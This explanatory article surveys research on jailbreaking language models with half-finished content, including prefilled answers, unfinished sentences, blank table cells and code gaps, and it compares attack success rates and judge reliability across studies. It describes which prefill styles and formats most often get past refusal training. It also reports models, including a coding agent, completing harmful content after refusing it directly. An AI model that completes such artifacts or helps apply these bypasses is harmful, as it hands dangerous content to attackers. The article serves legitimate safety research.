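# Why language models complete half-finished harmful documents

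## How models answer, refuse and fill in forms

Large language models are programs that produce text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models that their developers have trained further to follow instructions, hold a conversation and refuse some requests. If a user asks one of them how to make a weapon, it will normally reply that it cannot help.

Models refuse less reliably when the harmful content is the missing part of something already begun. A model may decline a request in conversation, then write the same content into the one empty cell of a table the user presents. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents*, define one version of this failure as a model refusing a direct request for some text but generating that text once a programming task turns out to need it. Their harmless example is a short program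 with placeholders in a list of names. An older chatbot asked the user what to do about the gaps. A recent one supplied names but checked with the user before going further. The same recent model, working as a coding agent (a model that can run programs and edit files), ran the program, read the error message, filled in the names and ran it again until it passed. Users want this behaviour when the blanks are names, which makes the harmful case awkward to train away.

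### Predicting the next token

Models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Write x for the request and y_<t for the tokens of the answer that already exist at step t. The model then assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one:

P(y_t | x, y_<t)

Software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

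P(y | x) = P(y_1 | x) × P(y_2 | x, y_1) × … × P(y_T | x, y_<T)

The formula does not distinguish between tokens in y_<t that the model produced and tokens that somebody typed in. A refusal is also a sequence of tokens, and the model produces one only if its opening words are likely enough to come next at some step. They may well be at the very start of an answer, but after the fourth item of a numbered list, the most likely continuation is a fifth item.

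Developers first train a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model has not been trained to refuse requests or even to answer questions. It continues a question with whatever tended to follow such questions in its training text.

### What post-training adds

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example requests with good responses, and then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers, a scoring system grades them, and training makes the better-graded answers more probable. To teach refusal, they include examples of harmful requests followed by a polite "no", and the scoring system grades refusing these requests above complying with them. According to Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026), in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*, such training often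 teaches a model to give refusal tokens a high probability immediately after a harmful prompt. This affects the first few words of an answer, but may have little effect on later ones.

Current practice goes beyond stock refusals. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, describes reinforcement learning that trains the model to reason before it answers. Its main safety score is the rate of "safe completions", responses and actions that stay within policy, whether or not the model refuses outright. OpenAI also trained Astra against attacks written by other models, and kept one attacking model out of training to test whether the resistance would generalise. Refusal rates on the fixed set of attacks were high. Post-training can evidently do a good deal, but how far its effects generalise is still an open question.

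### A conversation is one running text

The model receives a chat as a single sequence of tokens, although the screen shows an exchange between two parties. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, whose software runs many open-weight models, states that all such models, "whether chat-trained or not, continue a sequence of tokens". Special markers show where each user or assistant turn begins and ends. The choice of markers is arbitrary, and two assistants built on the same base model can use different ones.

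To get a reply, the software adds the marker that opens the assistant's turn and lets the model continue. Without that marker, the model may continue the user's message instead. The software can also add the first words of the answer after the marker, called a prefill, and leave the turn open so that the model continues from them. In Hugging Face's example, the user asks for an answer in JSON, a format of named fields that other programs can read, and the developer supplies the beginning of the first field. Developers like prefills because they make a model keep to a format.

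In a prefill, someone other than the model writes the first k tokens of the answer, and the model generates the rest, starting at y_(k+1). If refusal training acted mostly on the first few tokens, a prefill skips the tokens it acted on. Struppek and colleagues found that open-weight models very often comply after a prefill.

Turn markers are a weaker boundary than they look. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) found that when a passage's style and its markers disagree, the model's internal representation of who is speaking depends largely on the style. Text that read like a user's message still registered as the user's when the markers labelled it as output from a software tool, and the effect was stronger for text in the assistant's own style. A model may therefore internally represent a partly written answer as its own if the answer sounds like the model.

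### The kinds of half-finished artifact

A half-finished artifact is any text, list, table, form, diagram or code file with parts missing that a model is to supply. The main kinds are these:

- an answer whose opening words someone else has written
- a sentence that stops partway through
- a numbered list with some or all of its items missing
- a table with empty cells, or a form with required fields
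- a code file that lacks some of its data or instructions
- a diagram with blank boxes or labels

The constraints that keep a model on task depend on the kind of document. For a cut-off sentence, they are only grammar and sense. Kim, Park and Choi (2026), in *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models*, studied such sentences and list openings and found that refusals tend to come after the sentence has ended. A form can be stricter because some interfaces use grammar-constrained decoding, which blocks every token that would break the format, so the model can't write an ordinary sentence of refusal. A code file may come with a test that fails until the gap is filled.

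Models also fill gaps in harmless documents. In the forms studied in *PhantomFill* (2026), they invent answers because the form requires them. Some of what looks like a failure of safety training may therefore be a more general tendency to fill gaps.

### How studies count failures

A typical study starts from a list of harmful test requests. Struppek and colleagues relied mainly on a set of 179, concentrated on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers put each request to a model, once plainly and once in the form under study, and pass the answers to a judge, which is usually another language model. The headline figure is the attack success rate. For N answers,

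ASR = (1/N) × the number of answers with H(y) > τ

where H(y) is the harmfulness score that the judge gives to answer y, and τ is a threshold that the researchers choose.

Papers differ widely in the threshold τ above which they count an answer as harmful. Kim and colleagues set τ at zero, so any harmfulness counts. Struppek and colleagues required at least 0.8 out of 1 from each of two judges, while Wu and colleagues counted only the top grade on a five-point scale. The number of attempts also affects the result. As a baseline, Struppek and colleagues sent each plain request 115 times, with no attack, and counted it as a success if at least one answer was harmful. One version of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model, gave at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. Rates from different papers are therefore seldom comparable, and comparisons within one paper, with the same judge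 and number of tries, are much more useful.

Judges also make mistakes. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four automatic judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled. One was a purpose-built classifier, and the other three were small general chat models given short grading instructions. Precision is the share of answers the judge called harmful that people had also labelled harmful. Recall is the share of answers people had labelled harmful that the judge also called harmful. The last column below is calculated from Gao's figures and shows the success rate a study would have reported with each judge.

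| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 0.835 | 0.974 | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.810 | 0.648 | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.940 | 0.174 | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.889 | 0.059 | 3% |

The same answers yield anything from 3% to 53%. Gao did not tune the instructions for the chat models, and larger ones might do better. With half-finished artifacts, harmful text and a refusal often appear in the same answer. When Gao put a single sentence of refusal before harmful text, the chat-model judges reversed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. Gao did not test a refusal placed after the harmful text, which is the order Kim and colleagues describe.

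The choice of judge can change which model looks safer. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) cites an attack that succeeded 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when scored by a rule-based judge. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger, Beyer and colleagues, 2026) found that safety judges do little better than chance on the output of attacks, and that the reported success of many attacks was partly due to answers wrongly flagged as harmful. The test was hard because people labeled only answers that an automatic judge had already flagged, which removed nearly all the plain refusals that any judge gets right. The near-chance result therefore applies only to contested cases, though these are the cases that determine an attack's success rate.

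The other weakness is that test sets consist of requests someone picked because they are harmful or because earlier models handled them badly, and ordinary users rarely send such requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that about 18% of the model's answers broke the rules in deliberately difficult conversations about harassment. In a sample meant to resemble ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that roughly 0.056% of turns did, a rate about three hundred times lower. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a lower estimate for the next model, 0.0086% of turns, but OpenAI changed its method in between, so the two estimates do not show a trend. Wu and colleagues also state that the workflows they constructed do not measure how common the failure is in ordinary use.

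High attack success rates matter because someone who wants harmful content will send whatever prompts work. The rates are a fair guide to what such a person could get from the bare model, though a poor one to what everyone else will encounter.

### The 2023 account of why refusal fails

Most later explanations go back to *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposed two types of failure to explain why people could so easily talk GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 out of refusing.

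Wei and colleagues called one reason that safety training fails "competing objectives". Developers train a model to predict text, follow instructions and be safe, and a request can set safety against the other two aims. Wei and colleagues tested this by asking models to begin their answers with particular words. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to seven of 32 test requests when asked to begin with an eager opening, and to two when asked to begin with a neutral greeting. Claude v1.3 refused every request in both conditions. Their explanation for GPT-4 was that refusals hardly ever follow an eager opening in its pretraining text, and that once an answer has begun, pretraining "heavily favors continuing over an abrupt reversal".

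The other type is mismatched generalization. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model has abilities that its safety training doesn't cover. Wei and colleagues' main example was Base64, a way of encoding text as strings of letters and digits, but they also listed requests for output in unusual formats such as JSON.

Wei and colleagues argued that larger models would not fix either problem. The first comes from the training objective: the method used to train GPT-4's predecessors penalised the model for drifting from the base model, even during safety training. Scale could make the second worse, because safety training has to cover each new ability. GPT-4 could read requests written in Base64, which GPT-3.5 could not, and it answered some that it would otherwise have refused. Wei and colleagues could not inspect the internals of either company's models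 and described their support for the hypotheses as indirect.

*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) still sorts failures into the same two types, but it restates the first as a conflict between being helpful and being safe. This version drops text prediction from the competing aims, although it may be the aim that matters most when a model completes a half-finished document.

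### Three views, and where they part

Three explanations of the behaviour are now in play, and each develops a piece of the 2023 account.

The continuation view is that models complete unfinished text because they were trained first and longest to predict text, and post-training only partly overrides this. On this view, a gap in a harmful document risks a harmful completion in any format, especially where a refusal would be an unnatural next line.

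According to the coverage view, developers taught refusal in ordinary prose, and this training does not carry over to tables, forms and code. On this view, the risk comes from the unfamiliar format, even when the document is complete.

The task-pressure view is that training to finish tasks outweighs training to refuse. The model keeps working until the task's completion checks pass, even when it has identified the content as harmful in its reasoning.

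The continuation, coverage and task-pressure views can all be true at once, of different models or even of the same one, but they make different predictions. Suppose a researcher writes the same harmful request twice in the same format, once complete and once with a piece missing. The continuation view predicts more harmful answers to the version with the gap, and the coverage view predicts no difference. The task-pressure view predicts that the gap will matter mainly when something checks that it has been filled.

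These explanations also differ on whether the model still detects the harm. Researchers can test this with a probe, a simple classifier that reads a property such as harmfulness from a model's internal activations. If task pressure is the cause, the signal should be present but outweighed by the pressure to complete the task. The coverage view best fits a signal that weakens as the format becomes less familiar, although a model might also detect harm in a table without having learned to refuse there. The continuation view predicts little about the signal, but it implies that refusals should appear where the text reaches a natural stopping point.

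The main practical disagreement is over the remedy. If the training examples include too few refusals in tables and code, adding more should largely fix the problem. On the continuation view, the model must learn to stop in the middle of a sentence or list, which is harder. If pressure to finish drives the behaviour, more examples of refusal may help little until declining also counts as completing the task.

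## The view that models carry on begun text: answers started for them

Prefill, in which someone else writes the first words of the model's answer, is the simplest test of the continuation view. Nothing else changes, and the answer is usually ordinary prose. If the model then supplies content it would otherwise have refused, the begun text is the obvious cause.

### What fixing the first words changes

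Write ŷ_1 to ŷ_k for the k tokens that a prefill fixes. Free generation then begins at token k+1:

y_(k+1) ~ P(· | x, ŷ_1, …, ŷ_k)

The sign ~ means the software draws the token from the distribution on the right. The model's input still includes the whole request x, and its parameters are the same, but it no longer matters how unlikely the model was to begin its answer with those k tokens.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, show why this matters with an extreme case. Suppose refusal training pushes the probability of the first token of a harmful answer h down to zero and leaves the later tokens alone, so that the rest would certainly follow if the first were in place:

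P(h | x) = P(h_1 | x) × P(rest of h | x, h_1) = 0 × 1 = 0

A model could assign probability zero to the first token of a harmful answer and probability one to the rest of the answer once that token is present. It would never give the harmful answer by itself, and it would pass any test that only sent it requests. If a one-token prefill supplied the first token, the model would complete the answer every time.

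The model could still refuse later, but in the text it learned from, a refusal is much more likely at the start of an answer than several sentences in. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of open problems, concluded that models of the time could not correct course once they had begun to agree.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that after a prefill a model has a 1% chance of returning to refusal at the end of each sentence. Its chance of refusing within ten sentences is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%. If training raised the chance per sentence to 20%, the chance within ten sentences would be 1 − 0.8^10, or about 89%, but the refusal would still arrive after five sentences on average. A real model's chance of refusing would change as the answer grew, and would probably fall if the harmful text kept accumulating.

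### How deep refusal training went in 2024

Qi and colleagues studied two small open-weight chat models, Meta's Llama-2-7B-Chat and Google's Gemma-7B, along with their base models. Given 330 harmful instructions, the Llama chat model opened with one of two stock refusal phrases 96.1% of the time, and the Gemma chat model opened with a single refusal phrase 96.7% of the time.

The researchers then started the base models' answers with refusal phrases like these. Without one, the Llama base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions and the Gemma base model to 85.4%. Adding a phrase reduced the rates to 2–16% for Llama and 1–14% for Gemma, depending on the phrase. Nobody had trained these models to refuse, but they had learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues. Safety training could therefore get most of its effect by changing the opening words of an answer.

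To find out whether it had done just that, Qi and colleagues took a harmful answer to each instruction and ran it through the chat model and the base model, token by token. At each position k they compared the two models' predictions for the next token, using a measure called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D_k = Σ_v P_chat(v | x, y_<k) × log [ P_chat(v | x, y_<k) / P_base(v | x, y_<k) ]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. D_k is zero where the two models make identical predictions and large where the chat model favours tokens that the base model gives little probability. For both Llama and Gemma, D_k was much higher over the first few tokens of a harmful answer than later, where the chat model predicted much the same text as a model with no safety training. Qi and colleagues called this "shallow safety alignment".

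They also fixed the opening of a harmful answer and let the chat model continue it. Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content for 42% of the instructions after five fixed tokens, 52% after ten, 56% after twenty and 57% after forty. Five tokens therefore produced about three quarters of the final rate. Even after forty tokens, 43% of the instructions got no harmful answer. Some of these failures were probably due to a lack of ability rather than the model recovering, because the base model gave harmful answers only 69% of the time without any prefill.

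Qi and colleagues offer two reasons why training didn't change how the model chooses later tokens. First, when people write example answers for a model to imitate, they don't write refusals that begin halfway through harmful instructions. Second, reinforcement learning grades answers that the model itself produces, and once the model reliably opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening for the grading to correct.

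This explanation is close to the coverage view, but it concerns position in the answer rather than format. Qi and colleagues also found that adding examples in which a refusal follows a harmful beginning made prefills much less effective, which fits both views. The base models are better evidence for the continuation view. An opening phrase steered them even though they had no refusal training that could fail to generalise, and Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that harmful prefills had a similar effect on base models. So the tendency to continue comes from pretraining, and the dispute is about how much post-training can counteract it.

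### Why training changes the later tokens so little

Training a model on refusals mainly changes the first few tokens of its answers, which is puzzling because developers train on whole refusals, often hundreds of tokens long. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trace this to autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a text predictor to keep extending whatever has begun. The strict form assumes that for any small number ε there is a position t_c after which the base model gives the next token of the answer a probability above 1 − ε.

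Training changes a model most where its predictions are worst. The usual training objective minimises −log p for each correct token, so the push on that token's score has size 1 − p. The push is 0.9 for a token the model gave a probability of 0.1, but only 0.01 for one it gave 0.99. Once a refusal has started, the base model can already predict how it continues, so training has little to correct. Lyu and colleagues prove a general version of this using the gradient of the next-token probabilities, which measures how far a small change in the parameters would move them. After position t_c, this gradient is smaller than C√(2ε), where C is a bound on how strongly the parameters affect the model's scores.

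Lyu and colleagues checked the assumption on two Llama base models, using 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both kinds of answer, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, then levelled off well below 1. They argue that even values around 0.5 are high for open-ended text, where many wordings would fit, so they see the result as supporting a softer form of the assumption. That seems fair, but it weakens the explanation. At a probability of 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, so autoregressive consistency should slow the learning of later tokens but not stop it.

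Another factor may therefore contribute. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributes the problem to training signals that concentrate on early tokens, but it explains that they do so because early tokens sit at the end of shorter chains of dependence in the training objective. It argues that this holds for all standard post-training methods.

Lyu and colleagues' other result fits less well with the idea that safety is only a few tokens deep. They found that a short harmful passage placed well inside a refusal could turn the rest of the answer harmful, and that a long stretch of refusing text before it did not reliably prevent this. The opening of an answer may matter so much only because it usually sets the direction, which later text can change.

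Diffusion language models are a useful comparison because they do not have to write from left to right. They fill in an answer's tokens over several passes, and may settle a word in the middle before one at the start. *Beyond Token Positions* (2026) found that refusals in these models take shape in the early passes, and that tokens settled early affect safety even when they are not at the beginning of the answer. Prefills at the beginning still had the largest effect, whether they were refusals or agreements. Both where a token is and when it is settled seem to matter, and a few early words can shape the rest of an answer even when a model does not write from left to right.

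### Prefill on open-weight models in 2026

The models that Qi and colleagues tested are now old, and developers have had time to respond. The survey by Struppek and colleagues shows how far they had got by early 2026. It covered 50 open-weight models from Alibaba, DeepSeek, Meta, Moonshot, OpenAI and Z.ai. The researchers devised or collected 23 kinds of prefill and wrote five versions of each for every harmful request, making 115 prefills per request. They gave two judge models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-Safeguard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard, the request and the tested model's continuation but not the prefill, so the judgments covered only text the tested model had written.

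Struppek and colleagues report two success rates. The more lenient one is the share of requests for which any of the 115 prefills worked. The other is the share for which any of the five versions of the most successful kind of prefill worked. For comparison, they also sent the requests without prefills the same number of times and grouped those attempts in the same way.

| Model | Any of 115 tries, plain | Any of 115 tries, prefill | Best group of five, plain | Best group of five, prefill |
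|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 671B | 83% | 99% | 54% | 96% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66% | 98% | 28% | 82% |
| Qwen3-2507 Instruct 30B | 6% | 97% | 3% | 92% |
| Qwen3-2507 Instruct 235B | 1% | 97% | 1% | 88% |
| Qwen3-Next Thinking 80B | 1% | 75% | 1% | 32% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1% | 25% | 1% | 17% |

DeepSeek-R1 is a poor test of prefilling because it gave harmful answers to most of the requests anyway. The two Qwen3-2507 Instruct models are much better tests. Without prefills, the larger one gave a harmful answer to only one of 179 requests, even after 115 attempts at each. With prefills, it gave harmful answers to almost all of them. Its refusal training worked almost perfectly at the start of an answer but offered very little protection once an answer had begun.

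Larger models were no safer in general. Among the Qwen3-2507 models that reason before answering, the rate for any of the 115 prefills rose with size, from 70% for the smallest to 84% for the largest.

How often a prefill worked depended heavily on its wording. Across six recent models, a generic expression of agreement worked for about 20% of requests on average, one that mentioned the subject of the request for 47%, and the most effective kind for 74%. Prefills with scrambled or broken-up text generally did badly. The continuation view would predict roughly this pattern, because a specific opening leaves fewer likely continuations than a vague one, which can still be followed by a refusal. Garbled text resembles little that the model saw in pretraining.

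#### Models that reason first

Reasoning models write out their working before their final answer, and Struppek and colleagues normally placed the prefill at the start of that working. When the prefill succeeded against the DeepSeek, Qwen3, GLM and Kimi models, the harmful content typically appeared in the working, often followed by a refusal in the final answer. The researchers counted these cases as successes because the working often contained well-organised instructions, and anyone who runs an open-weight model can read it. These success rates would overstate the danger for a service that hides the working from its users.

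These late refusals are also relevant to the continuation view. The models continued the begun text until it ended, then refused when a new piece of text began with its own opening words. The prefill had evidently not undone the refusal training, but the training had little effect until the model reached another place where an answer starts.

OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, by contrast, usually used their reasoning to explain briefly why the request was not allowed, and then refused, which is why the rate for GPT-OSS-120B in the table is only 25%. But when the researchers made the models skip the reasoning and start on the final answer, at least 99% of requests succeeded. With most kinds of prefill, skipping the reasoning also lowered GPT-OSS-120B's score on a set of maths problems by 10 to 54 percentage points, from 96%. Prefills adapted to a particular model raised the success rate without such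 a large loss in performance. One reached 92% on GPT-OSS-120B, and another raised the rate for Qwen3-Next Thinking from 32% to 55%.

Reasoning seems to help because it lets the model assess the request in its own words before it commits to an answer. The model can't do this if someone else writes the assessment or leaves it out.

Struppek and colleagues also compared prefilled models with versions whose parameters had been edited to remove refusals. When an attacker could try every prefill, the original models complied about as often as the edited versions. Another model compared pairs of answers for detail and clarity. It rated the prefilled answers better 87% of the time for GPT-OSS-120B, but rated the edited versions' answers better 86% and 92% of the time for the two Qwen3-Next models. The Qwen models' tendency to refuse may have partly persisted, making their prefilled answers less detailed.

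The survey's rates are a limited measure of danger. Most of the requests were general questions that needed little reasoning, and nobody checked whether the harmful answers were correct. The evidence on whether models continue harmful answers started for them is much stronger than the evidence on whether those answers would be useful to anyone.

### Why commercial models scored so much lower

By 2025, attackers who refined their prefills automatically had succeeded more than 99% of the time on some models. The rates that Kien Do of the security company Trend Micro published in 2026 look surprisingly low by comparison. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash failed on 15.7% of tests, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet on 8.3%, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 1.4% and 0.5%. Three other models scored zero because the services running them rejected the prefill.

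Do also tested Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on Trend Micro's own infrastructure, and it failed only 3.3% of tests, whereas Struppek and colleagues had reported 98% for the same model. Do's results therefore don't show that commercial developers had solved most of the problem.

Much of this gap comes from the way the two studies count. Do ran 420 tests on each model and reported the share that succeeded. Struppek and colleagues gave an attacker 115 tries at each request and needed only one to work. If every try had an independent 3.3% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 115 would be

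1 − 0.967^115 ≈ 98%

The match with Struppek and colleagues' figure is partly luck, because the number of tries can't explain their other results. Five tries at 3.3% each would succeed at least once about 16% of the time, yet at least one of the five versions of their best kind of prefill worked on 82% of requests to Qwen3-32B. Individual prefills must have worked far more often in their tests than in Do's.

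One likely reason is that the tests covered different content. Do's requests were for malicious code and for the system prompt, the developer's hidden instructions to the model, whereas Struppek and colleagues asked mainly about weapons. Keeping a system prompt confidential is a different task from refusing to explain something dangerous, so a model may be good at one and poor at the other. Do also used different prefills and averaged the results across weak and strong ones. Commercial services may also have filtered some harmful output, but that would not explain the low rate on a Qwen model that Trend Micro ran itself.

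*Do* does not report how often the same requests succeeded without a prefill, so it is impossible to tell how much the prefill added. The low rates are therefore weak evidence that commercial models resist continuation better than open-weight ones. Settling that would require giving both groups of models the same requests and the same number of attempts, with and without a prefill.

### Models that go back on a begun answer

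Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that some models contradict text inserted into their turn, which should never happen if models simply continue whatever they find there. The researchers used harmless questions of taste, such as whether a model prefers indie games or blockbusters, and kept only those that a model answered consistently. They then inserted text arguing for the opposite choice, let the model continue, and afterwards asked it whether it had written the inserted text.

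When the inserted text was the first 25 or so words of the answer, Claude Opus 4.5 identified it as foreign but went along with it in 28% of cases. In another 12%, it returned to its usual choice without identifying the text as foreign. When the inserted text was part of the model's reasoning, it returned to its usual choice 49% of the time. It never described unaltered text as foreign.

The 28% is some evidence that recognising a prefill is not enough to stop a model from continuing it, but the researchers asked about authorship only afterwards, so the model may not have been using that knowledge while it wrote. The 49% is more of a problem for a simple version of the continuation view. A plausible reply is that reasoning often contains second thoughts, so a change of mind there is a natural continuation. But if any reversal can count as natural after the fact, the view no longer predicts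 anything. It has to specify beforehand where reversals are likely, such as in reasoning or at the start of a new section, and where they are not.

A preference about games is also a much weaker reason to abandon a started answer than a request for help with a weapon. The experiment shows that at least one recent model can abandon one, but not how often it would do so if the content were harmful.

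### The objection that users can't write the model's words

A person using an ordinary chat window controls only their own messages. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats control over the start of the answer as "a different threat model" from attacks that work through the prompt. If this objection holds, prefill studies describe a danger that most deployed systems do not face.

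As a point about risk, this is partly right. Some major providers reject prefills, and Anthropic stopped accepting them with Claude 4.6. But anyone can write the start of an answer for an open-weight model running on their own computer, and Do found that common software for serving such models accepts prefills by default. Do also reports that when a developer asked OpenAI to support prefills, one of the company's engineers declined because "it's so effective, it gets around some of our policy/safety training".

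The objection has less force against prefill as evidence about how models work, because a model can reach the same state by other routes. One is to ask for an eager opening, as Wei and colleagues did with GPT-4 in 2023. Qi and colleagues describe two more. Attackers can search by computer for a string of text that, when added to the user's message, makes the model likely to produce an agreeable opening itself. They can also vary the settings that control how software picks tokens and sample repeatedly until an answer lacks the usual refusal phrase. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, these two methods succeeded for 37% and 55% of harmful instructions respectively, without any prefill. An ordinary chat user would be unlikely to do either by accident, but both show that an opening the model writes itself can have the same effect as one written for it.

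A half-finished document in a user's message won't necessarily have as strong an effect as text placed at the start of the model's answer. The model still generates the first token of its own turn, where refusal training is strongest. Wang, Chen and colleagues found in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Output Prefix Jailbreaks* that a snippet's position matters a great deal, and that a simple snippet at the very beginning of the output was especially effective. A table with one empty cell, pasted into a user's message, is in a weaker position, so success rates from prefill studies probably overestimate how often the model will complete it.

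## Unfinished sentences, numbered lists and blanks

Most users can't write the opening of a model's answer (a prefill), but anyone can send a request that stops partway through a sentence or contains blanks. If the continuation view is right, such a request should also lead to harmful completions, though less reliably than a prefill.

### The same questions, finished and unfinished

Kim and colleagues tested this by writing each harmful question in two versions. The complete version ended with a question mark. In the incomplete version, a comma replaced the question mark, and a few words followed that left the sentence open. They tried nine types of ending:

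- methodological, which starts to name a way of doing the thing
- structural, which opens a numbered step
- sequential, which announces a first item
- instrumental, which starts to name a tool
- illustrative, which introduces an example
- attributive, which starts to cite a source
- affirmative, which agrees to help
- hypothetical, which treats the matter as a supposition
- corrective, which starts to correct what came before

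The paper's main text describes six types of 30 questions each, "totaling 210", but six times 30 is 180. "Six" is almost certainly a mistake, because the appendix lists seven categories, which would give 210, and the tests on commercial models used 1,890 prompts, which is 210 questions times nine endings.

The six models were two sizes of Google's Gemma 3, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B as both a chat model and a base model. All five chat models gave harmful answers more often to the incomplete versions. The base model can't be compared this way because it usually wrote nothing after a complete question.

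Their threshold for success, any harmfulness score above zero, is too lenient, since their own instructions to the judge define scores up to 0.2 as "no harmful content". They also reported results for stricter thresholds, and the difference survives:

| Score an answer had to exceed | Complete | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26.4% | 38.4% |
| 0.2 | 22.5% | 35.6% |
| 0.5 | 13.8% | 25.0% |
| 0.8 | 9.2% | 17.5% |

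Leaving the question unfinished multiplied the rate by about 1.5 at the most lenient threshold and by 1.9 at the strictest one shown. The judge almost never scored either version above 0.9.

Incomplete questions also drew more harmful answers than complete ones whichever judge was used. For the Llama chat model and the sequential ending, human raters found harmful answers to 24.8% of complete questions and 47.1% of incomplete ones. The rates were higher with the automatic judge used in the main tests (32.9% and 63.3%) and much lower with OpenAI's moderation tool (5.7% and 18.1%). On 200 unsafe questions from another collection, the same model's rate rose from 59.0% to 75.1% when the questions were left incomplete.

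### Inside and outside the user's turn

These figures are weaker evidence about ordinary chat than they seem. The main tests apparently left out the turn markers, since in one published example a Qwen model responds to a complete question by continuing in the voice of the person asking. Without markers, nothing separates the unfinished sentence from the model's continuation, much as with a prefill.

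Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison with markers on two models:

| Model | Turn markers | Complete | Incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (chat) | no | 32.9% | 57.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (chat) | yes | 16.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | no | 24.3% | 32.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | yes | 42.4% | 65.5% |

With markers, the gap for Llama shrank from 25 percentage points to 1.5, which is small enough to be due to chance with 210 questions. For Qwen, the gap grew from 8 points to 23, and the markers also made the model more harmful overall. Kim and colleagues do not explain the Qwen result. So an unfinished sentence in a properly marked user's turn had a large effect on one small model and no clear effect on another.

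A study of two older models suggests that the turn boundary affects whether a model refuses. In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) put the same invitation to continue either inside the user's turn or just after it. Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct usually refused when the invitation was inside the turn, and complied much more often when it came after. Since the wording was the same, the difference must come from its position. However, the researchers let the models write only 32 tokens, too few to show whether a refusal would have followed.

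### Refusals that wait for the end of the sentence

Late refusals turned out to be common. Kim and colleagues divided each answer Y into three parts:

Y = Y_pre ‖ Y_term ‖ Y_post

Y_term is the token that completes the user's sentence, Y_pre is whatever the model writes before it, and Y_post is everything after. Harmful content appeared mostly in Y_pre and refusals mostly in Y_post. Models wrote more tokens before beginning to refuse when a question was incomplete than when it was complete, and the number rose substantially when an added instruction discouraged the model from ending the sentence.

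The continuation view predicts this pattern. The coverage view gives no particular reason to expect refusals to begin only after a full stop, since a model that hadn't learned to refuse in some format shouldn't start refusing in that format a sentence later.

However, part of the pattern may come from how the researchers identified refusals. The judge looked for phrases such as "I'm sorry, but I can't", which normally begin a sentence. A model can also avoid harm by finishing the user's sentence harmlessly, and Kim and colleagues note that Qwen3-4B tends to reinterpret requests safely instead of refusing outright. Such answers count neither as harmful nor as early refusals. The finding is therefore better evidence of when models explicitly refuse than of when they first start to avoid harm.

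### Neurons that end sentences and neurons that extend them

If a model refuses only once a sentence has ended, making it end sentences sooner should produce earlier refusals. Kim and colleagues tried this by changing individual neurons, which are units inside a model, each with a numerical activation. They called a neuron a termination neuron if its activation correlated at 0.25 or higher with the appearance of a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark.

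To find continuation neurons, they gave the model two opposing instructions. One told it to keep writing without ever ending the sentence, and the other told it to stop immediately if a request was harmful. Continuation neurons were those active under the first instruction but not the second:

N_continuation = N_keep going \ N_stop if harmful

They made up less than 1% of the neurons in the layers studied. While the model wrote, the researchers multiplied the activations h of the chosen neurons by a factor α:

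h ← α × h

A factor of 0.25 weakens the neurons, while 2 and 4 strengthen them. The tests used Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B.

Raising the factor on termination neurons from 0.25 to 2 produced more immediate refusals and fewer harmful answers. At 4, the models refused less often again and began producing unrelated text. Strengthening the continuation neurons increased the share of harmful answers. Weakening them with a factor of 0.25 made the models refuse more harmful requests while still answering nearly as many harmless ones. Other abilities declined little, except that Qwen's score on a general knowledge test fell from 42.8% to 35.5% when the factor was 4.

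The termination neurons are the better evidence because Kim and colleagues chose them for their link with punctuation, without any reference to harm, and strengthening them still led to refusals. They found the continuation neurons by comparing two instructions, only one of which mentions harmful requests, so some of these neurons may relate more to safety than to continuing sentences. In a further test, strengthening the continuation neurons made the models answer more harmless questions that look dangerous and refuse fewer harmful ones. Kim and colleagues interpret this as a general suppression of refusal.

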